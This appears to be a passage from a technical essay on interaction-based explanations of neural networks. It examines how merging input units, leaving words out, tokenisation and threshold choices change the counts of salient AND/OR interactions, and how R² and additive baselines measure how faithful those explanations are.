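Suppose a researcher has calculated the effects I(S) for small units, such as single words. She then joins some of them into larger units, and keeps or masks all the parts of a larger unit together. We can say that a set of small units touches a larger unit if it contains at least one of its parts. For a set B of larger units, the merged effect is

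I′(B) = the sum of I(S) over all sets S that touch every unit in B and no other unit.

To prove this, we make only the units in B visible. By the matching theorem, the change in output is the sum of the effects of all sets of small units inside B. Each of these sets touches some group C of the larger units, so we can add up the effects for each C. The change in output is then the sum of these totals over every non-empty C inside B. The merged effects have this same property, and only one assignment of effects to sets can have it, so the totals must be the merged effects.

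*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) proves the rule for a game in which one group of players merges into a single player. Merging one group after another extends the rule to any division of the input.

The example "not very good" offers two ways to merge neighbouring words:

| Division | Effects of single units | Effect of the pair |
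|---|---|---|
| "not" and "very good" | −0.5 and 2.9 | −3.6 |
| "not very" and "good" | −0.4 and 2.0 | −2.8 |

The effect of 2.9 for "very good" is the sum of 0.1 for "very", 2.0 for "good" and 0.8 for the two together. The pair effect of −3.6 is the sum of the three original effects that link "not" to at least one of the other words (0.0, −3.0 and −0.6). Both divisions account for the full change of −1.2, but when "very good" is a single unit, we can no longer see that "very" strengthens "good".

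Kępczyński and Skibski criticise merging for this reason, saying that it "ignores interactions within the group". In their example, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Merging A with B gives the new player a Shapley value of 1, and so does merging A with C, although A and C don't work together. Both mergers leave two effects, but the effects differ in order. If A and B merge, their joint product becomes a first-order effect, while C and D still form a pair. If A and C merge, the new player forms one pair with B and another with D.

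The rule depends on masking a larger unit with the same values as its parts. If a researcher replaces each small patch with its own average colour, but each large region with that region's average colour, the masked images differ and the rule no longer applies.

OR interactions follow the same rule, because the OR formula is the AND formula with visible and masked units swapped. But if the researcher repeats the AND-OR optimisation after merging, the output may split differently between the two types. The new effects then don't have to be sums of the old ones.

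### Merging cannot add nonzero interactions

Each set of small units corresponds to exactly one set of larger units, the ones that contain its members, so each original effect is a term in the sum for exactly one merged effect. A merged effect can be nonzero only if at least one of its terms is nonzero, so merging can't increase the number of nonzero effects.

The total strength A can't rise either when units merge, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. At a fixed threshold τ, at most A/τ interactions can be salient, so merging units can't raise this limit.

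But merging can remove every interaction. In the earlier example, the output is +1 when an odd number of the ten units is visible and −1 when the number is even, and all 1,023 effects are nonzero. If we merge the units into five pairs, the number of visible units is always even, so the output is always −1 and all 31 merged effects are zero. For a single pair, the two units' individual effects and their interaction add up to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Masking whole pairs therefore can't show that the network still responds to every unit.

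### Why the count can still rise

Published counts include only effects above a threshold, and merging units can increase the number of effects above it. Suppose units 1 and 2 have effects of 10 and −9, units 3 and 4 have effects of 0.4 and 0.3, and the pair of units 3 and 4 has an effect of 0.2. All other effects are zero.

| Units | Nonzero effects | Count at 5% of the strongest | Count at a fixed threshold of 0.5 |
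|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, −9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 merged | 10, −9, 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| both pairs merged | 1, 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

When units 1 and 2 merge, their effects almost cancel. The strongest effect falls from 10 to 1, so the relative threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and three weak effects become salient although they are unchanged. A fixed threshold prevents this increase, but not the one that occurs when units 3 and 4 merge, because three effects that were each below the threshold add up to one above it.

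The total output change is 1.9 in every row, because merging doesn't affect the complete input or the fully masked one. A threshold of 2 percent of this change would be 0.038, which would give counts of 5, 4, 3 and 2. This is another reason to base the threshold on the output change, although weak effects could still add up to more than the threshold.

Merging can also lower the count without making the explanation sparser. Suppose an output starts at 1 and doubles with each visible unit. With three units, all seven effects equal 1, so the count is 7. If units 2 and 3 merge, the count drops to 3: the new unit has an effect of 3, its pair with unit 1 also has an effect of 3, and unit 1 keeps its effect of 1. If all three units merge, a single effect of 7 remains. The count falls from 7 to 1, but all possible interactions are salient at every stage.

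Merging ten such units into five pairs reduces the count from 1,023 to 16. The original effects are equally strong at every order, but a merged effect that involves k pairs is the sum of 3^k original effects, because each pair can contribute its first unit, its second unit or both. The merged effects therefore range from 3 for one pair to 243 for all five, and only the high-order ones, which involve at least three pairs, exceed the relative threshold of 12.15 and count as salient.

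Larger units combine far more effects. If the nine parts of a motorbike in Li and Zhang's experiments were equally large, each would contain about 278 of the 2,500 points, and the effect of a single part would be the sum of 2^278 − 1 effects among points. That number has 84 digits. We can't tell from the sum whether the effects inside a part are few and strong or many and weak.

Larger units also reduce the effect of noise. In the earlier example with ten units, random fluctuations of 0.01 in the outputs produced about 58 false interactions. If the units are merged into five pairs, each interaction effect is a sum of at most 32 outputs instead of 1,024. If the strongest effect is still 3, the expected number of false interactions falls to about 0.01. A study with large units may therefore report fewer interactions simply because noise produces fewer false ones.

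### Leaving some words out

A researcher can also keep the units small but study only some of them and leave the rest visible, as Ren, Gao and colleagues did with ten words per passage. Let R be the set of unchosen words. The measured effect of a set S of chosen words is then

the sum of I(S ∪ R′) over all subsets R′ of R, including the empty one.

The proof resembles the one for merging. When a set T of chosen words is visible together with all of R, the output is v(∅) plus the effects of all sets inside T ∪ R. Sets without any chosen words contribute the same amount whatever T is, so they combine with v(∅) into a new starting value, v(R). Every other set consists of some chosen words S from T and some unchosen words R′. Grouping these sets by S and adding up their effects gives the sums in the rule. Ren, Gao and colleagues prove the same result in a lemma and use it to connect interactions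 with Shapley values.

If 10 words are chosen from a 30-word passage, the 20 unchosen words have 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets R′. Each of the 1,023 reported effects therefore combines 1,048,576 effects among single words. Another 1,048,575 effects involve only unchosen words and become part of the starting value.

The interactions among the chosen words therefore don't explain the whole prediction. Suppose the log odds of the next word are −10 when everything is masked, −6 when only the unchosen words are visible, and −1 when the whole passage is visible. The interactions account for the increase from −6 to −1, but not for the increase from −10 to −6.

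Leaving out even one word can reverse an effect. In "not very good", suppose only "very" and "good" are chosen:

| Effect | "not" masked | "not" visible | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| good | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| very, good | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The effect of "good" is positive or negative depending on whether "not" is visible. Averaging over the two contexts makes the effect look mildly positive, which is wrong in both.

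### Visible, masked or faded backgrounds

If a researcher masks the unchosen words, the measured effects are the original effects of sets of chosen words. This makes them easier to interpret, but the network then processes a few isolated words, which are very different from normal text. Leaving the unchosen words visible keeps the input more natural.

Li and Zhang used a compromise for photographs of faces. They annotated nine parts, such as the nose, chin and left eye, but these didn't cover the background. They blended the masked and original backgrounds at strengths α from 0 (fully masked) to 1 (fully visible), then averaged each interaction effect over all strengths.

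The result depends on how the network responds to a faded background. If an effect changes in proportion to α, the average is halfway between the masked and visible values. If the effect stays at its masked value until α reaches 0.2 and then jumps to its visible value, the average is 80 percent of the way to the visible value. The average can't be calculated only from effects measured with each unit fully masked or fully visible, because it also includes partly faded backgrounds.

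However, we can calculate how much each interaction contributes if we assume that an interaction involving m background units is proportional to the product of their strengths. Its effect is then proportional to α^m, which averages 1/(m + 1). An interaction with one background unit therefore counts for half, and one with nine counts for a tenth.

Ren, Gao and colleagues show that the same weights appear in the Shapley interaction index. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a family of measures that includes this index. Each measure calculates the interaction of a set S in the presence of every possible set of other units and takes a weighted average, which is always a weighted sum of the effects of all sets that contain S. These measures vary all the units outside S, whereas the calculation for faces varies only the background.

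The choice of background can greatly change the count. The table gives, for four simple rules, the number of salient interactions among ten words chosen from a thirty-word text. The last column averages over every set of visible unchosen words, with equal weights.

| The output rises by 1 | Other 20 words masked | Other 20 words visible | Average over all backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| if any of the 30 words is visible | 1,023 | 0 | 1,023 |
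| only if all 30 words are visible | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| if two particular chosen words and one unchosen word are all visible | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| for each visible word | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the visible words already raise the output, so the chosen words can't add anything. Something similar could happen in real text if a passage names a city twice and only one mention is among the chosen words. Masking that mention may have little effect because the network can still use the other. Such repetition between the chosen and unchosen words could partly explain the low counts on SQuAD. It is hard to say how common this is without measuring the same passages with the other words masked.

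Averaging doesn't solve the problem. In the first row, the chosen words matter only when all 20 other words are masked, which happens in about one in a million backgrounds. The averaged effects are therefore tiny, but they are all equally strong, so all 1,023 exceed 5 percent of the strongest. Averaging can also hide strong interactions, because an effect of +1 with a masked background and −1 with a visible one may average to zero.

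Treating the whole background as one additional unit would be more informative. The result would be easy to interpret, because the effect of S together with the background equals the effect of S with the background visible minus its effect with the background masked. Li and Zhang list this property of the interaction effect, as do Ren, Gao and colleagues. For ten chosen words, the researcher would have to calculate 2,048 outputs instead of 1,024. This would show which interactions depend on the other words, but not which of those words they depend on.

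### What a low order means

If the background is masked, the order of an interaction has its ordinary meaning. A second-order effect involves two words and doesn't require any others to be present.

If the other words stay visible, the order counts only the chosen words. In the third row of the table, the network's interaction involves three words, but its measured order is 2 because one of them is always visible. In a thirty-word text, a measured pair can include interactions among 2 to 22 words. When the background is faded, the order likewise counts only the annotated parts, and interactions that also involve the background contribute with reduced weight.

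This affects the evidence for Ren, Gao and colleagues' assumption that high-order interactions vanish. Their experiments couldn't have identified the 100-word pattern they consider implausible. If three of its words were among the chosen ten and the other 97 were always visible, the pattern would appear as a third-order interaction. Their finding that high-order effects are close to zero means that the models' outputs rarely depended on many of the chosen words appearing together.

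Merging can also lower the order of an effect but cannot raise it, because any k small units fall within at most k larger ones. For example, if a network recognises a wheel only when all of its points are visible, the effect is an interaction among hundreds of points, but it has order 1 when the wheel is a single unit.

Merging can still raise the share of strength at high orders, because low-order effects may cancel. Suppose units 1 and 2 have effects of 10 and −10, and units 1 and 3 have a pair effect of 1. Single units then account for 95 percent of the total strength. If units 1 and 2 merge, their effects cancel and only the pair effect remains, so the network appears to rely entirely on interactions between units.

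Conclusions about how simple a network is therefore apply only to interactions between the chosen units. In one experiment, Li and Zhang trained image classifiers to tell birds from background regions after colouring all the birds blue and the backgrounds red. Interactions among several parts of the image usually made up a small share of the interaction strength, so Li and Zhang concluded that the networks had collapsed to a simple model. This is probably right, given such an obvious colour difference. But they divided the birds into eight parts, such as the head, wing and tail, so the measurement alone can't rule out complicated interactions among the pixels of a wing.

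Li and Zhang also found that high-order interactions were more sensitive to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to mislead the network. For a classifier of handwritten digits, their measure of sensitivity rose from 0.81 at order 1 to 14.89 at order 6. They suggest choosing models with fewer high-order interactions because such models could be more robust. This advice makes sense only when the models are compared on the same units, because merging the parts of a digit in pairs could turn a sixth-order interaction into a third-order one without making the network any harder to mislead.

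### Are meaningful units the right level?

Whether a network has few interactions also depends on how the input is divided. In the sky example from the first section, ten blue patches gave 1,023 AND interactions. Merging the patches into five regions reduces the number to 31, and merging them into two reduces it to 3. If the whole sky is one unit, there is only one interaction.

Ren, Gao and colleagues say such a pattern can be treated as a single concept. The merging rule confirms this, since the 1,023 positive and negative effects add up to exactly 1. But the researcher must know in advance which patches belong together. If she splits the sky between two units that also contain trees or buildings, she gets three interactions for the sky instead of one.

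They also describe their proof of sparsity as independent of the choice of input variables. The theorem can be applied to any division of the input, but its assumptions may hold for one division and fail for another, so a researcher who changes the units has to test them again. Suppose an input has four units, and the output rises by 6 when only units 1 and 2 or only units 3 and 4 are visible. It doesn't rise for single units or any other pair, and it rises by 3 for any three units and by 4 for all four. The average rise is then 0, 2, 3 and 4 for one to four visible units, so the monotonicity assumption holds. If we merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the average rise is 6 for one visible unit and 4 for both, so the assumption fails.

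There is still a good case for large, meaningful units. Explanations are for people, and Li and Zhang argue that people prefer a small number of explicit concepts to a large number of vague features. Nobody could read a list of interactions among 2,500 points, but "the light, front wheel and middle frame together raise the score" is easy to understand. Named parts also correspond across inputs. Each motorbike has a front wheel, so researchers can check whether the same interaction recurs in different motorbikes, whereas point number 812 may be in a different place on each object.

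Merged interactions are also exact for questions about whole parts. If we want to know how the output changes when the nose and mouth are masked, the effects among nine facial parts give the complete answer, so we don't need the effects among pixels. I think this convincingly supports the claim that a few interactions among meaningful parts explain the outputs when those parts are masked. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the network has learned only a few patterns, because it may have learned any number of patterns within the parts.

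A low count could also be less impressive because researchers can choose the units. There are 115,975 ways to group ten units, including leaving them all separate, and about 30 million ways to choose ten words from thirty. If a researcher tried many of these and reported only the lowest count, it would be misleading. Nothing in these studies suggests that anyone did this, and annotating the parts before calculating any interactions largely prevents it.

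It is also easy to check how much the choice of grouping matters. Once a researcher has the outputs for ten small units, she can calculate the AND effects for every grouping by addition, without running the network again. She could then report how the count varies across groupings with the same number of units, and where the count for the meaningful grouping falls in that range.

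## What do tests with words, tokens, patches and superpixels show?

The merging rule links the effects of small units exactly to those of larger ones, but it can't be used to predict how many strong effects a real network has at each level. Two papers from the Shanghai group tried other units for images and found that the strength curves still fell steeply. Neither paper compares counts for the same images at finer and coarser divisions.

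### Larger squares on handwritten digits

Ren, Gao and colleagues varied the size of the units for networks that recognise the handwritten digit three in images from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 × 28 pixel digits. The original units were 3 × 3 pixel squares, which Li and Zhang had placed using key points on each digit. Ren, Gao and colleagues enlarged the squares to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, drew a normalised strength curve for each size, and concluded that the size "did not clearly affect" the sparsity.

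They mention only that they enlarged the squares, so each image presumably kept its eight to ten units. In that case, the test changed the size of the units but not their number, and ten units have 1,023 possible interactions whatever their size.

Enlarging a square also differs from merging two units because it adds background pixels that didn't belong to any unit. Ten squares cover 90 of the 784 pixels at the smallest size and 490 at the largest, if they don't overlap. But MNIST digits fit inside a 20 × 20 pixel box, so the largest squares probably do overlap, and the researcher then needs a rule for when to mask a shared pixel.

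Li and Zhang mask digits with black, which is already the background color. A pen stroke is only a few pixels wide, so much of the area added to the units looks the same masked or visible. The units therefore changed less than their area suggests.

The curves also don't rule out a change in the count. Larger squares hide more of the digit, which may increase the strongest effect and so raise the relative threshold.

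Testing finer division would mean cutting the existing units into smaller ones. Cutting ten squares of 6 × 6 pixels into quarters would give 40 units and about 1.1 trillion masked versions of each image, so the test is feasible only if it starts with very few units.

### Superpixels instead of face parts

Li and Zhang checked whether sparsity depends on parts that people had marked by hand. They tested two classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, that detect glasses in photographs of faces. They used superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour, instead of the nose, chin and other annotated parts.

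They produced the superpixels with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). The user chooses roughly how many superpixels to make, k. For an image with N pixels, SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of g = √(N/k). It then assigns each pixel to the nearby centre with the smallest distance

D = √(d_colour² + m² · (d_space / g)²),

where d_colour is the difference in colour, d_space is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much position matters compared with colour. SLIC moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment, usually about ten times. Finally, it attaches stray fragments to neighbouring regions.

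The strength curves for both networks were again steep, which is evidence that the steepness doesn't depend on a person choosing the parts. Li and Zhang also found strong interactions among superpixels that together formed half a face or both eyes.

The superpixel test isn't evidence about small units. Twenty superpixels would already require more than a million masked versions of each image, so the number of superpixels was probably not much higher than the number of annotated parts, which was nine. With ten superpixels, a 200 × 200 pixel image has a grid spacing of 63 pixels, so one superpixel can cover an eye, an eyebrow and part of the cheek.

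The superpixel test shows only curves, with no count of interactions to compare with one for the annotated parts. Even with both counts, the units would differ in more than shape, because superpixels cover the whole photograph, while the annotated parts left out the background, which Li and Zhang faded in and out.

They report that the strong interactions also recur across photographs. This is harder to verify for superpixels than for named parts, because a superpixel's number doesn't identify a particular part of the face. If the faces are aligned, superpixel 7 will usually lie in about the same place in each photograph, since SLIC starts from a regular grid, but its borders will follow the colours of that photograph.

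### Blocks of features in image networks

In their 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues masked blocks of an early layer's output rather than pixels or superpixels. This output is a grid of locations, each with a list of numbers describing the nearby part of the image. The grid measures 112 × 112 locations for VGG-16 and 56 × 56 for the ResNets. After trimming the edges, the researchers cut it into 25 blocks, each 22 × 22 locations for VGG-16 and 10 × 10 for the ResNets. They chose 10 blocks as units and never masked the other 15.

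If the neighbouring blocks stay visible, masking a block removes only part of the network's information about the corresponding image patch. In ResNet-18, a block corresponds to about 40 × 40 pixels of the image, but each location at this layer already combines information from an area of 43 × 43 pixels, as we can calculate from the network's filter sizes. The locations just outside a masked block therefore contain information about pixels almost as far in as the block's centre.

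This could make the interactions weaker or fewer, because later layers may recover some of the missing information from the neighbours. The problem is smaller in VGG-16, where each location depends on only 14 × 14 pixels and a block corresponds to about 44 × 44 pixels.

Masking features also leaves out everything the network does before that layer. If the first layers combine two nearby edges into a corner, the corner is already part of the block. The counts for these image classifiers therefore reflect how the later layers combine blocks of features and give little information about how the whole network combines pixels.

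Zhang and colleagues merged the 25 blocks into 13 units and ran each network on all 8,192 masked versions to check the assumptions of their theorem. They don't report an interaction count for the 13 units, but the same outputs would be enough to count AND interactions among them and among any larger units made from them.

### Words and tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or long word may become several.

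Li and Zhang give the effects of some words on OPT-1.3B's prediction of the next word, "glucoses", after "Diabetes is a chronic condition that affects how the body uses and stores". "Diabetes" alone has an effect of 3.10, and "body" and "stores" together have an effect of 3.08. If the tokenizer splits "Diabetes" into "Di" and "abetes", the 3.10 is the sum of three token effects, one for each fragment and one for the pair. We can't tell from the word's effect whether these are, for example, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.8 or 1.5, 1.6 and 0.

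Masking single tokens also produces texts that no one would write. If a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", masking the first token leaves a word with the opposite meaning. In an invented example, "happy" alone raises the log odds of a favourable review by 2, "un" alone has no effect, and "unhappy" lowers the log odds by 2. Masking tokens then gives an effect of 2 for "happy" and an interaction of −4 between the two tokens, while masking the whole word gives a single effect of −2.

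The −4 shows only that the model can recognize the word, but it still affects the count. If five other words each have a separate effect of 0.15, they all exceed the relative threshold of 0.1 for whole words, and the count is 6. With tokens, the strongest effect doubles, which raises the threshold to 0.2 and reduces the count to 2. At a fixed threshold of 0.1, switching from words to tokens would instead raise the count from 6 to 7.

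Zhang and colleagues avoid broken words by masking all the tokens of a word or phrase together. This preserves the text's length and the positions of the remaining words.

This is a sensible choice for an explanation that people will read, although it hides any interactions within a phrase.

Chen and colleagues used tokens as units in their test on film reviews but didn't repeat it with whole words, so the test can't show how the number of interactions changes when the units do.

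The predicted word can also span several tokens. If "glucoses" consists of two tokens, a researcher can measure the probability of the first token or multiply the probabilities of both. Measuring only the first may give the same output for "glucoses" and another word that begins with the same token, so the two methods could produce different interactions even when the input units are identical.

### Stones on a Go board

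The choice of unit is less arbitrary in a board game. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied the open-source Go program KataGo. They used single stones as units, so they didn't need to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. They masked a stone by removing it from the board, so they didn't need to invent a baseline value either.

They let KataGo play both sides to produce positions, then selected five white and five black stones from each. The other stones stayed on the board. The output was the log odds of a white win, as estimated by the part of KataGo that evaluates positions. They calculated both AND and OR interactions and allowed small corrections for noise.

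Zhou and colleagues call the result sparse because 80 to 85 percent of the interactions had negligible effects. The other 15 to 20 percent amounts to roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,046 possible interactions. If the percentages refer to AND and OR interactions separately, that is 150 to 200 of each type. By comparison, the highest average in the group's 2026 study, which also included both types, is 79.1.

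The difference is striking because Zhou and colleagues use a high threshold for salient interactions, 15 percent of the strongest effect. If they also used this threshold to decide which effects were negligible, lowering it to the usual 5 percent would give an even higher count.

Go may be a harder task than recognising a motorbike, since moving one or two stones can decide a game. Masking could also partly explain the result. Most of the interactions involved many stones, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to KataGo having learned from positions with similar numbers of black and white stones. Removing stones can create very unequal positions, on which its estimates are biased. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a few dozen interactions are enough for every trained network with ten input units.

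To make the patterns easier for players to learn, the researchers also looked for groups of stones that appear together in several interactions. For example, if stones 1, 3 and 8 appeared together in three interactions, the researchers would estimate the contribution of the whole group. They formed these groups after calculating the interactions among single stones, so the finer results remain available.

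### Explanations with hundreds of units

By not calculating every effect, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) can explain the outputs of language models on inputs with far more units, up to about 1,000. The units are words in film reviews and in a reading comprehension dataset, and sentences in a dataset of questions about several Wikipedia articles. Two further examples use whole documents and image patches.

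Sparsity is measured here as the share of Fourier coefficients that are nonzero in an approximation of the model. The share is around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent, but this is weak evidence for sparsity because the method could hardly give anything other than a tiny share. With 400 units there are about 10¹²⁰ coefficients, while the experimental settings require roughly 33,000 masked versions of the input. Even an approximation with 33,000 nonzero coefficients would have a share of about 10⁻¹¹⁴ percent.

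The fidelity is therefore more informative. Kang and colleagues test the approximation on 10,000 random masked versions of each input, and it predicts the outputs better than methods that give each unit a single score. With 400 units, however, a random version nearly always has between 170 and 230 units visible, so the test covers half-masked texts thoroughly but provides much less evidence about texts with only a few words missing.

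The number of Fourier coefficients also can't be compared with the Shanghai group's counts, because one coefficient can correspond to many AND interactions. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients partly because an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers, which searched for AND interactions directly, failed in practice when there was too much noise. Anyone counting AND interactions among many small units will face the same problem.

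*ProxySPEX* (2025) continues this line of work and aims to find the interactions with fewer runs of the language model. It treats identifying which combinations of inputs matter as a first step, before research into how the model processes them.

*H-Sets* (2026) looks for sets of interacting features in three types of image classifier. It uses the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, to measure how the influence of one input value changes with another. The paper criticises some earlier image methods as coarse because they use only superpixels. An earlier version, *Hessian Sets*, starts from pairs of interacting features and uses outlines from an image segmentation model to make the sets easier to understand.

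*H-Sets* reports a sparsity score, where higher is better. For VGG on ImageNet, the score falls from 0.98 with one set to 0.92 with nine, and the other two networks have similar scores. The researchers choose the number of sets, so that number isn't a count of the interactions in the network. The results also depend on an interaction threshold and a limit on set size, and both may need adjusting for each type of network.

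### Do other explanations change with the input format?

Studies of tabular data give some indirect evidence that the form of the input matters. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a classifier fixed and changed how the data represented age and race. They measured each feature's importance with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

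In one example, Hwang and colleagues replaced a person's exact age with one of 12 age ranges. The importance of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth. Merging two racial categories, such as White and Black, could bring the importance of race close to zero. SHAP compares a person with other people in the data, so it can't detect the influence of a difference that the new categories remove. The researchers warn that a company could use such changes to hide discrimination.

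*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) adds a control for random variation. Like SHAP, the popular method LIME estimates importance from random samples, so both give slightly different results each time. Patel trained a classifier to predict income and grouped ages into three, five or ten ranges, with two ways of setting the boundaries. Patel then explained the predictions for the same 120 people under each of the six conditions, and compared the differences between conditions with the differences from repeating the calculation.

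In all six conditions, the importance of age under SHAP changed by more than the random variation, typically by 2.4 to 59 times as much. Under LIME, it did so in only two. The order of the features hardly changed, unlike in Hwang and colleagues' example. The two studies used different datasets, classifiers and encodings, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

Both studies change the values that the classifier receives. Patel proves that, for SHAP, grouping ages is equivalent to explaining the original classifier after moving each person's age to the middle of its age range. Merging two words into one unit, by contrast, leaves the complete text and the fully masked text unchanged. The studies are therefore a reason for caution about input formats in general, but they don't show how much interaction counts change when units merge. Patel's control would also be useful for interaction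 counts, because repeated AND-OR optimisations can select different interactions from the same outputs.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would count interactions for the same network and inputs at several levels of division, with each larger unit made up of whole smaller units. For a short text, the levels could be 16 tokens, 12 words, 6 phrases and 3 clauses. The units should cover the entire text, so that no words remain visible in the background. For images, larger units should be made by merging neighbouring superpixels, because running SLIC again with a smaller k might produce borders that cut across the old ones.

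Only the finest level requires running the network. A text of sixteen tokens has 65,536 masked versions, which would take about 11 minutes to run at 100 versions per second. A hundred such texts would take about 18 hours.

The threshold should be the same absolute value at every level, such as 2 percent of the average output change. Each count should also come with a fidelity measured using only the salient interactions.

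Noise affects small units more. If the outputs fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.56 in the effect of all 16 tokens but only 0.08 in the effect of all six phrases. To account for this, the researcher could correct the 65,536 outputs once and use the corrected values at every level, then repeat the counts without corrections.

The published language model counts show why both versions are necessary. Ren, Gao and colleagues allowed corrections of up to 4 percent of the total output change before counting interactions on SQuAD. They also removed noise before measuring how interaction strength varies with order, so the weak high-order effects they found are not evidence that the original outputs had little noise.

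The simplest first analysis would use only AND interactions, for which the merging rule holds exactly. A second could add OR interactions and repeat the optimisation from several starting points at each level. A difference between words and tokens would be convincing only if it exceeded the variation between repeats.

Suppose a text has 30 salient interactions among eight phrases, and a researcher then divides it into 16 tokens. If the count grows in proportion to the number of units, it rises to 60, which would support the claim that the network combines its inputs in relatively few ways. If 12 percent of the possible interactions are still salient, the count rises to about 7,700, and the low counts in earlier studies would be due in large part to their small number of units.

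Low counts are harder to interpret when the input units are large. A sentence split into three clauses has only seven possible interactions, so merging its words into those clauses must reduce a count of 30. If random groups of neighbouring words give the same count as meaningful phrases, the reduction comes only from having fewer units.

A first test could use MNIST, which needs little compute. Sixteen squares of 7 × 7 pixels cover an image exactly and merge into eight rectangles, then four larger squares. Some corner squares will be all black and add no interactions, so the researcher should report how many squares contain part of the digit.

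## Is there a better measure than a count above a threshold?

A low count can leave out many weak interactions that add up to a large effect, depending partly on their signs. Suppose ten units have 53 salient interactions, and each of the other 970 is 4 percent as strong as the strongest. On the complete input, those 970 add up to 38.8 times the strongest if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 1.25 times if their signs are random.

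The discarded effects also matter less when more of the input is masked. With five of the ten units visible, only 31 of the 1,023 sets are fully visible. If the weak effects are spread evenly over the sets, about 29 of them contribute to the output. Even if these 29 all have the same sign, they add up to only 1.2 times the strongest effect. Any measure of the discarded effects' contribution therefore depends on which masked inputs it includes.

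### How R² measures fidelity

The usual choice is R², the coefficient of determination, calculated over all masked versions of an input. For each set T of visible units, the prediction h(T) is v(∅) plus all the retained effects that are active when only T is visible. Then

R² = 1 − Σ (v(T) − h(T))² / Σ (v(T) − v̄)²,

where both sums run over all 2^n sets and v̄ is the average output. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. It is negative if they are worse than that.

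In the example "not very good", the five effects above the 5 percent threshold give an R² of 0.998. The two strongest effects, 2.0 for "good" and −3.0 for "not" and "good" together, give 0.91 on their own.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test with the 100 strongest interactions on each input and got an R² of 0.997 ± 0.002 across their models. The remaining error is 0.3 percent of the variance, so a typical prediction is off by about 5.5 percent of the standard deviation of the outputs. This is a very good fit for only 100 of 2,046 possible interactions.

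Some of this result follows from the extraction method, which requires the full set of effects to match every masked output to within 2 percent of the average output change. For example, if an input has an average output change and its ten words contribute equally and separately, the standard deviation of its outputs is 16 percent of that change, so the full set must have an R² of at least 0.984. The new finding is that cutting the list to 100 interactions loses little accuracy.

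How they combine the inputs also matters. They sum the squared errors over all inputs and divide by the summed variances, so inputs with large output changes dominate. Suppose ten sentences have an output variance of 100 and an R² of 0.999, while ninety have a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.9. The pooled R² is 0.991, but the average R² is 0.91. Kang and colleagues calculate R² separately for each input and average the results, which gives every input the same weight.

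### What would the salient interactions achieve alone?

The models in the 2026 study average 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions, all fewer than the 100 in this test. For the sparsest model, about 90 of the 100 interactions are below the threshold. The main article doesn't report the figure that would support the count, the R² for the salient interactions alone.

Leaving out the effects below the threshold could noticeably worsen the fit. Suppose ten words each contribute a tenth of the total output change, and there are also 45 AND effects and 45 OR effects for pairs of words. Each pair effect is worth 1 percent of the total change, with a random sign. At a threshold of 2 percent, the count is 10. All 100 effects together reproduce the outputs exactly, while the ten salient ones still fit well but leave about 6 percent of the variance unexplained (an R² of about 0.94).

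For a model that averages 79 salient interactions per sentence, the 100 strongest include only about 21 weak ones, so the loss is probably smaller. But a sentence with 200 salient interactions would lose half of them if the list stopped at 100.

Papers should also report R² with and without the constant that Zhang and colleagues add for each input, so that readers can see how much the listed interactions explain.

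### Additive and pairwise baselines

An R² of 0.997 may not be strong evidence for interactions, because an additive model, which has none, might come close to it. With ten units, an additive model has 11 parameters (a constant and one weight for each unit). A pairwise model adds a weight for each of the 45 pairs, for a total of 56. Both are shorter than a list of 100 interactions, and neither requires a search through 2,046 candidates.

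A researcher who already has all 1,024 outputs can fit the additive model without running the network again. The best weight for a unit is the average output when it is visible minus the average when it is masked. In "not very good", the weights are −2.15 for "not", 0.35 for "very" and 0.75 for "good", and the R² is 0.65. The five salient effects clearly fit the outputs better.

Shapley values are a poor substitute for fitted weights because they have to add up to the change on the complete input, which can make them worse at predicting the other masked versions. For the same three words, they give an R² of only 0.36. For long texts, the R² of SHAP can fall below zero, so *ProxySPEX* uses the LASSO as its additive baseline. The LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

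In that comparison, the LASSO's accuracy levelled off as the number of masked versions grew, while the predictions with interactions kept improving. This is better evidence that interactions matter than a high R² alone. Kang and colleagues also tested models that included all interactions up to a fixed order. On short inputs, some of these were nearly as accurate as their own method, so a pairwise model is a serious alternative for ten units.

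The error table that Ren, Li and colleagues published in 2023 doesn't show how good a simple model can be. It compares their exact effects with Shapley values and with the Shapley–Taylor index, which keeps the low-order effects and divides the remaining ones among sets of the highest permitted order. For the television news network, the mean squared error was 125.5 for Shapley values, 182.0 for the index up to pairs and 177.7 for the index up to triples. Adding pairs can't raise the error of a fitted model, because the pair weights can always be set to zero. Their formula for Shapley values also leaves out v(∅), so part of the error may come from a missing constant.

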